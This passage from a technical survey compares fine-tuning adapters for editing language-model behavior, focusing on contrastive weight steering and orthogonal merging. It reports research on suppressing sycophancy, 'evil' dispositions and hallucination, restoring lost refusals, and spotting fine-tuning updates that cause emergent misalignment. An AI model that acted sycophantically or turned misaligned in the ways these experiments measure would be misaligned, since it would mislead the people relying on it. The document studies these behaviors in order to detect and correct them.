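- An adapter may win because its parameters suit the optimizer. Clark suggests checking whether the advantage survives under plain gradient descent.
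- Starting from singular directions may help only because training begins closer to the pretrained weights.
- Few papers compare adapters with everything else held equal, and most use models with one to seven billion parameters.
- The best geometry may depend on the task. Rotation may suit image generation but not tasks where magnitudes have to change.
- Clark developed AntiPaSTO with these ideas in mind, and used AI to guide the survey without being able to vouch for every claim in it.

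The general idea is sound, and removing a constraint while keeping everything else the same is a good way to test it. But published wins over LoRA are poor evidence for it, because many depend on settings. The post cites DoRA and PiSSA as some of its cleanest evidence, but most of DoRA's lead over LoRA disappeared when Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both, and PiSSA did worst in PEFT-Arena. Also, if an orthogonal adapter's win is evidence that angles matter, then the success of the unconstrained controls in image generation and speech is evidence that angles matter less.

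The post has even less evidence on generalization. Clark scores each method out of eight and gives the most weight, two points, to out-of-distribution generalization. Of the nine methods in the published scorecard, only AntiPaSTO receives those two points.

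## Steering by adding and subtracting LoRA updates

LoRA failed in Clark's honesty experiment, but it has worked well for other behavioral edits. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, Fierro and Roger (2025) trained one LoRA adapter on a behavior and another on its opposite, then used the difference between the two to steer a model. The edits often worked on questions unlike the training data, which is the strongest evidence that additive updates generalize. Fierro and Roger didn't test a rotation, so their results don't show whether OFT would have done better or worse.

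### What the subtraction removes

The method builds on *Editing models with task arithmetic*, which introduced the task vector, a model's fine-tuned weights minus its weights before fine-tuning. Adding this vector to the weights strengthens what the model learned from fine-tuning, and subtracting the vector weakens it.

A task vector also contains whatever else the model picked up in training, such as the length and format of the answers. Fierro and Roger's method, contrastive weight steering, tries to remove these side effects. If θ₀ is the original model and the two fine-tunes change its weights by τ₊ and τ₋, the steering direction is

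w = (θ₀ + τ₊) − (θ₀ + τ₋) = τ₊ − τ₋,

and the steered model is θ₀ + kw. A positive k strengthens the behavior and a negative k weakens it. The original weights cancel, and so does anything the two adapters learned equally. If τ₊ = c + b and τ₋ = c − b, where c is the shared part, then w = 2b. The cancellation is only approximate in practice, because the two adapters train on different answers.

In the two-neuron layer, suppose one fine-tune adds (0.1, 0.2) to w₁ and the other adds (0.1, −0.2). Subtracting the second update from the first cancels the shared 0.1 and leaves (0, 0.4). Scaling this difference by k = 1.25 adds (0, 0.5) to w₁, the same edit that reduced the angle between the neurons from 53.1° to 26.6°. With k = −1.25, the angle widens to 79.7°. The method therefore doesn't preserve angles, and it doesn't limit how far the weights move. If both LoRA adapters have rank r, the combined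 update has rank at most 2r.

To make the training data, Fierro and Roger had the model answer simple questions under a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that asked for the trait or its opposite. They removed the system prompt before training, so each adapter learned to produce the behavior without the instruction.

### Tests on unfamiliar questions

The main comparison was with activation steering, which, like RepEng, changes a model's activations rather than its weights. Fierro and Roger used one version of it, persona vectors, and tested four kinds of edit:

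- **Sycophancy.** On questions further from the training data than those in earlier work, activation steering was surprisingly weak. Weight steering did better, especially at changing the content of an answer and not just its tone.
- **Sycophancy learned from a task.** A model trained on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user's suggested answer was always right. In the test the suggestion was always wrong. Weight steering again did better at reducing the sycophancy this training caused.
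- **Evil.** The training data consisted of written answers, and the test asked the model to choose between ethical and unethical actions. Weight steering carried over better to direct multiple-choice answers. When the model reasoned first, activation steering more often produced a final answer that contradicted the reasoning, although the exact format of the question also mattered a lot.
- **Refusal.** After training that taught a model never to refuse school mathematics questions, the researchers tried to restore refusals using only a narrow set of extremely harmful requests. The test phrased harmful requests as mathematics problems. Weight steering worked and activation steering on the same data didn't. Mixing the refusals into the mathematics training also generalized surprisingly well, so subtraction isn't the only way to get this result.

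In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, Fierro and Roger say that weight steering often achieved stronger control on unfamiliar data before it degraded general capabilities. They also say it partly reversed the sycophancy and loss of refusals that fine-tuning had caused, while keeping the task gains.

The direction can also help monitor training. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on narrow bad examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. Fierro and Roger measured the cosine similarity between a fine-tuning update and their "evil" direction. With a few odd exceptions, this identified the updates that came from data known to cause emergent misalignment, without needing an example of the model misbehaving. They used LoRA because it worked better for monitoring than full fine-tuning, which favors low-rank updates over unrestricted ones but doesn't show how rotations would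 compare.

The evidence on side effects is more limited. Fierro and Roger acknowledge that they measured side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests and that a fuller assessment would require broader capability tests. They also used fairly simple, controlled tasks and only one form of weight addition.

### What the multiple-choice tests can miss

A later comparison shows why broader tests matter. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (Perin, Boscaini and colleagues, 2026) reports a rerun of contrastive weight steering on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using rank-32 LoRA and also training the input and output embeddings. The researchers prompted each model to be evil, hallucinate or be sycophantic, and subtracted the matching direction to suppress the trait. GPT-4.1 mini scored how strongly the answers showed the trait, from 0 to 100. The last two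 columns show how much contrastive steering changed accuracy, in percentage points.

| | No edit | Activation steering | One adapter subtracted | Contrastive steering | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 95.4 | 58.7 | 8.6 | 1.6 | +0.13 | +0.08 |
| Llama, hallucination | 97.5 | 79.1 | 26.0 | 3.3 | −4.05 | −76.80 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 92.1 | 53.7 | 32.3 | 24.9 | −0.25 | +0.53 |
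| Qwen, evil | 69.9 | 12.8 | 24.5 | 0.0 | −0.89 | −62.85 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 79.9 | 38.6 | 33.7 | 0.0 | −0.39 | −3.94 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 64.7 | 10.9 | 10.5 | 5.8 | −0.42 | +1.89 |

Contrastive steering suppressed the trait more than activation steering or a single adapter in all six cases, so the second adapter seems worth training. In four cases it did little harm to the model's other abilities. In the other two, the model lost most of its ability to solve school mathematics problems, though its score on the multiple-choice MMLU test fell only slightly. Llama's GSM8K accuracy fell from 77.10% to 0.30%, while its MMLU score fell by four points.

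The edit made Llama useless for this task, but the 0.30% score probably reflects a change in how it answered rather than a loss of arithmetic ability, as with some of the lowest scores in PEFT-Arena. The judge also rated the model's answers less coherent, at 65 out of 100 compared with 91 before the edit.

The edits may also have been stronger than necessary. Perin and colleagues chose k to make each trait as strong as possible while the answers stayed coherent, which gave values between 4 and 18. To suppress a trait, they reversed the sign without choosing k again. The Qwen edit against evil used k = 14 and brought the score to exactly zero, so a weaker version might have suppressed the trait almost as well with less damage, as rewinding did in PEFT-Arena. Perin and colleagues also had their own method to promote and didn't test whether contrastive steering generalized to unfamiliar questions.

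Their method is additive too, and it did much less damage. It needs no training. It finds the direction s, of length 1, in which a layer's outputs differ between answers that show the trait and answers that don't. In the convention used here, it then adds

ΔW = α q sᵀ, with q = Σ ±σᵢuᵢ,

where uᵢ and σᵢ are the layer's input directions and singular values. The signs are chosen so that a typical input pushes the output toward s. Because the uᵢ are perpendicular and have length 1, q is as large as the whole matrix W₀, and the update's size is exactly α‖W₀‖. Perin and colleagues used values of α from 0.03 to 0.05 in 6 to 17 layers, and edited only one attention matrix in each.

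The update adds multiples of q to every neuron, so it generally changes the angles between them. Even so, on Llama it reduced the evil score to 0.5, hallucination to 1.9 and sycophancy to 14.6, and neither MMLU nor GSM8K fell by more than 0.4 points. The largest drop on Qwen was 5.9 points, on GSM8K. On unfamiliar tests with Llama, 11 of 12 scores moved in the intended direction, mostly by a few points. Subtracting the evil direction raised accuracy on Moral Stories, a test of moral judgment, from 50.1% to 55.5%. These results are good evidence that a small additive edit can change a disposition with little loss of capability, even if it doesn't preserve angles.

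### A small test with DeLoRA

Clark tried contrastive weight steering with DeLoRA, which learns an update's direction and strength separately. In a comment on Fierro and Roger's post, Clark described the test as a quick, fairly anecdotal replication on a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Clark wanted to reduce the model's emphasis on authority as a moral value without changing its other values.

DeLoRA scored 19.03 on Clark's steering measure, which rewards changing the intended answers and leaving others unchanged. An engineered prompt scored 17.36. Eight activation-based methods scored higher than DeLoRA, with the best reaching 52.90, and five scored lower. DeLoRA changed how much the model valued authority by only −0.89 on average, compared with −2.98 for the prompt, but it had the smallest variation of any method. For both DeLoRA and the prompt, the unwanted change in how much the model valued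 care was about 55% as large as the intended change.

These comparisons are rough. The scores for the other methods come from a published run on Qwen3.5-4B, so the table may mix two models. Clark also set DeLoRA's strength by a different rule and expected a larger effect after correcting this. Clark planned to include LoRA and DoRA in the corrected run, which would have allowed a comparison of adapters. Clark, who comments as wassname, has since written about other steering projects, and no LoRA or DoRA results seem to have appeared.

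Clark also predicted that PiSSA, SSVD, DeLoRA or OFT might generalize better than LoRA in this method and have fewer side effects. The DeLoRA test isn't evidence for or against the prediction about OFT, because DeLoRA is an additive adapter.

### Combining several edits

An advantage of additive updates is that we can add them in any order and later remove one exactly by subtracting it. The effects on behavior are less predictable. When Perin and colleagues added the contrastive edits against all three traits to Llama, the evil score was 0.0, hallucination 5.6 and sycophancy 5.5. Sycophancy fell much further than with its own edit alone, but GSM8K accuracy was 1.5%, so the damage from the hallucination edit carried over.

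Although the weights of the edits add exactly, their effects on the model can interfere with or partly cancel one another. On Qwen, adding the edit against evil to the edit against sycophancy made the sycophancy edit less effective, raising the sycophancy score from 5.8 to 30.1. But adding the hallucination edit to the edit against evil raised GSM8K accuracy from 15.7% to 54.2%.

Rotations don't combine this way. If M is the average of two orthogonal matrices R₁ and R₂, then

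MᵀM = (2I + R₁ᵀR₂ + R₂ᵀR₁)/4,

which equals I only when R₁ and R₂ are the same. For example, the average of a 30° rotation in one direction and a 30° rotation in the other multiplies every vector by 0.866. Adding the weight changes causes a similar problem. Adding the change from a 30° rotation twice moves w₁ from (1, 0) to (0.732, 1), which has length 1.24 and has turned by 53.8°. Two actual rotations would turn it by 60° and keep its length at 1. In two dimensions this error stretches both neurons equally, so the angle between them survives. In larger layers, different directions can stretch by different amounts, which changes the angles too.

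Multiplying R₁ and R₂ does give an orthogonal matrix, but above two dimensions the result usually depends on the order.

### Merging rotations through their generators

*Orthogonal Model Merging* (Yang, Shi and Liu, 2026) solves this problem by combining the skew-symmetric matrices Q that generate the rotations. The sum of skew-symmetric matrices is also skew-symmetric, so the Cayley transform turns it into a rotation.

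Their method, OrthoMerge, averages the matrices Qᵢ from N fine-tuned models. Changes in different directions partly cancel in an average, so it then multiplies the result by

c = Σ‖Qᵢ‖ / ‖ΣQᵢ‖.

This makes the merged Q as large as the individual ones are on average. If five models' changes are perpendicular to one another and equally large, c is √5, or about 2.24. When edits conflict directly, the correction can make the merged rotation much larger than the plain average. In two dimensions, merging a 30° rotation with a 20° rotation in the opposite direction gives 25° instead of about 5°.

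Yang, Shi and Liu fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B separately on science, commonsense, social knowledge, programming and mathematics, then merged the five models. They measured retention as the average score on a multilingual test and AGIEval, a set of general exams. TSV-M is a merging method based on the SVD.

| Adapter and merging method | Five training subjects, % | Retention tests, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.83 | 38.31 |
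| LoRA, updates added | 43.89 | 40.85 |
| LoRA, TSV-M | 40.68 | 38.98 |
| OFT, updates added | 41.46 | 40.78 |
| OFT, TSV-M | 44.97 | 40.48 |
| OFT, OrthoMerge | 46.25 | 41.80 |

OrthoMerge has the best scores in both columns. But every merged model did better than the original on the retention tests, so there was no overall forgetting to prevent. OFT and LoRA retained about the same amount when their updates were simply added, even though adding rotations does not generally produce a rotation. OrthoMerge's lead over added LoRA updates is about one point. The adapters also differed in size, since LoRA of rank 32 had several times as many parameters as OFT with blocks of 32.

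The size correction also mattered more than orthogonality. On the five training subjects, averaging the rotation matrices directly gave 39.53%. Averaging the Qs, which keeps the result orthogonal, gave 41.01%, slightly less than adding the OFT updates to the weights. Adding the size correction raised the score to 46.25%. Multiplying the five rotations gave 40.76% and cut the mathematics score from the original model's 17.8% to 8.6%, which the researchers attribute to excessive rotation. They don't test an additive merge with the same size correction, so their results don't show how much of OrthoMerge's lead comes from preserving angles.

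### The rotation inside an ordinary update

Yang, Shi and Liu also apply their method to models trained by LoRA or full fine-tuning. They split each fine-tuned matrix W into a rotation of the original and a remainder:

W = RW₀ + ρ.

R is the orthogonal matrix that brings RW₀ as close as possible to W. The SVD WW₀ᵀ = UΣVᵀ gives R = UVᵀ. The method then merges the rotations through their generators, merges the remainders by addition, and combines the two results.

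In the two-neuron layer, adding (0, 0.5) to w₁ changes only one neuron, but the rotation closest to this update turns both neurons by 14.0°. Applying that rotation to the original weights reduces their distance from the updated weights from 0.5 to 0.356. An additive update can therefore contain a substantial rotation even if nobody intended one.

The researchers tested two versions. One extracts a rotation from the whole update, and the other uses only the changes to neurons that moved against the average of all the models being merged. The table shows average retention test scores, in percent, for five models based on Llama-3.2-3B and three based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which handles images and text. TIES is a merging method that drops some of the changes to reduce conflicts.

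| | Llama: no rotation | Llama: whole update | Llama: conflicts only | Qwen: no rotation | Qwen: whole update | Qwen: conflicts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates added | 44.01 | 44.21 | 44.23 | 71.98 | 72.38 | 72.43 |
| TIES | 44.20 | 44.17 | 44.69 | 69.16 | 70.19 | 69.25 |
| TSV-M | 44.53 | 44.74 | 44.68 | 68.99 | 70.86 | 69.16 |

The original Llama model scored 43.03%, so there was again no overall loss. The original Qwen model scored 72.88%, which makes it the better test of forgetting. Extracting the rotation recovered nearly half of what TSV-M had lost and about a quarter of what TIES had lost. Simply adding the updates, without extracting the rotation, caused less forgetting than either TSV-M or TIES did with the rotation extracted.

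Two other findings count against angles as the explanation. The version that uses only conflicting changes gave the largest retention gain on Llama, even though its rotational part was very small and almost the whole update remained additive. When the researchers replaced the exact calculation of R with a faster approximation, the whole-update version's average score on the Llama models' training subjects rose from 35.48% to 36.03%. They conclude that strict orthogonality isn't always necessary. The finished model doesn't preserve the original angles in any case, because it includes the remainders.

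For behavioral edits, a bigger problem is that the merged models lost much of each edit. The Llama model trained for safety scored 80.5% on safety tests, up from 31.4% before training. After merging, the scores ranged from 40.4% to 50.9%, with or without the rotation step.

The same generators would allow a direct test of contrastive steering with rotations. One could train two OFT adapters on opposite behaviors and apply the Cayley transform to the scaled difference between their generators, k(Q₊ − Q₋). This preserves the angles between neurons at any k, but a large k may still damage the model. In two dimensions, a difference that rotates by 5.7° at k = 1 rotates by 70° at k = 14. To compare this method with LoRA, one could choose k separately for each so that both suppress the trait equally on unfamiliar questions, then measure the damage with tests that require written answers, such as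 GSM8K. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.
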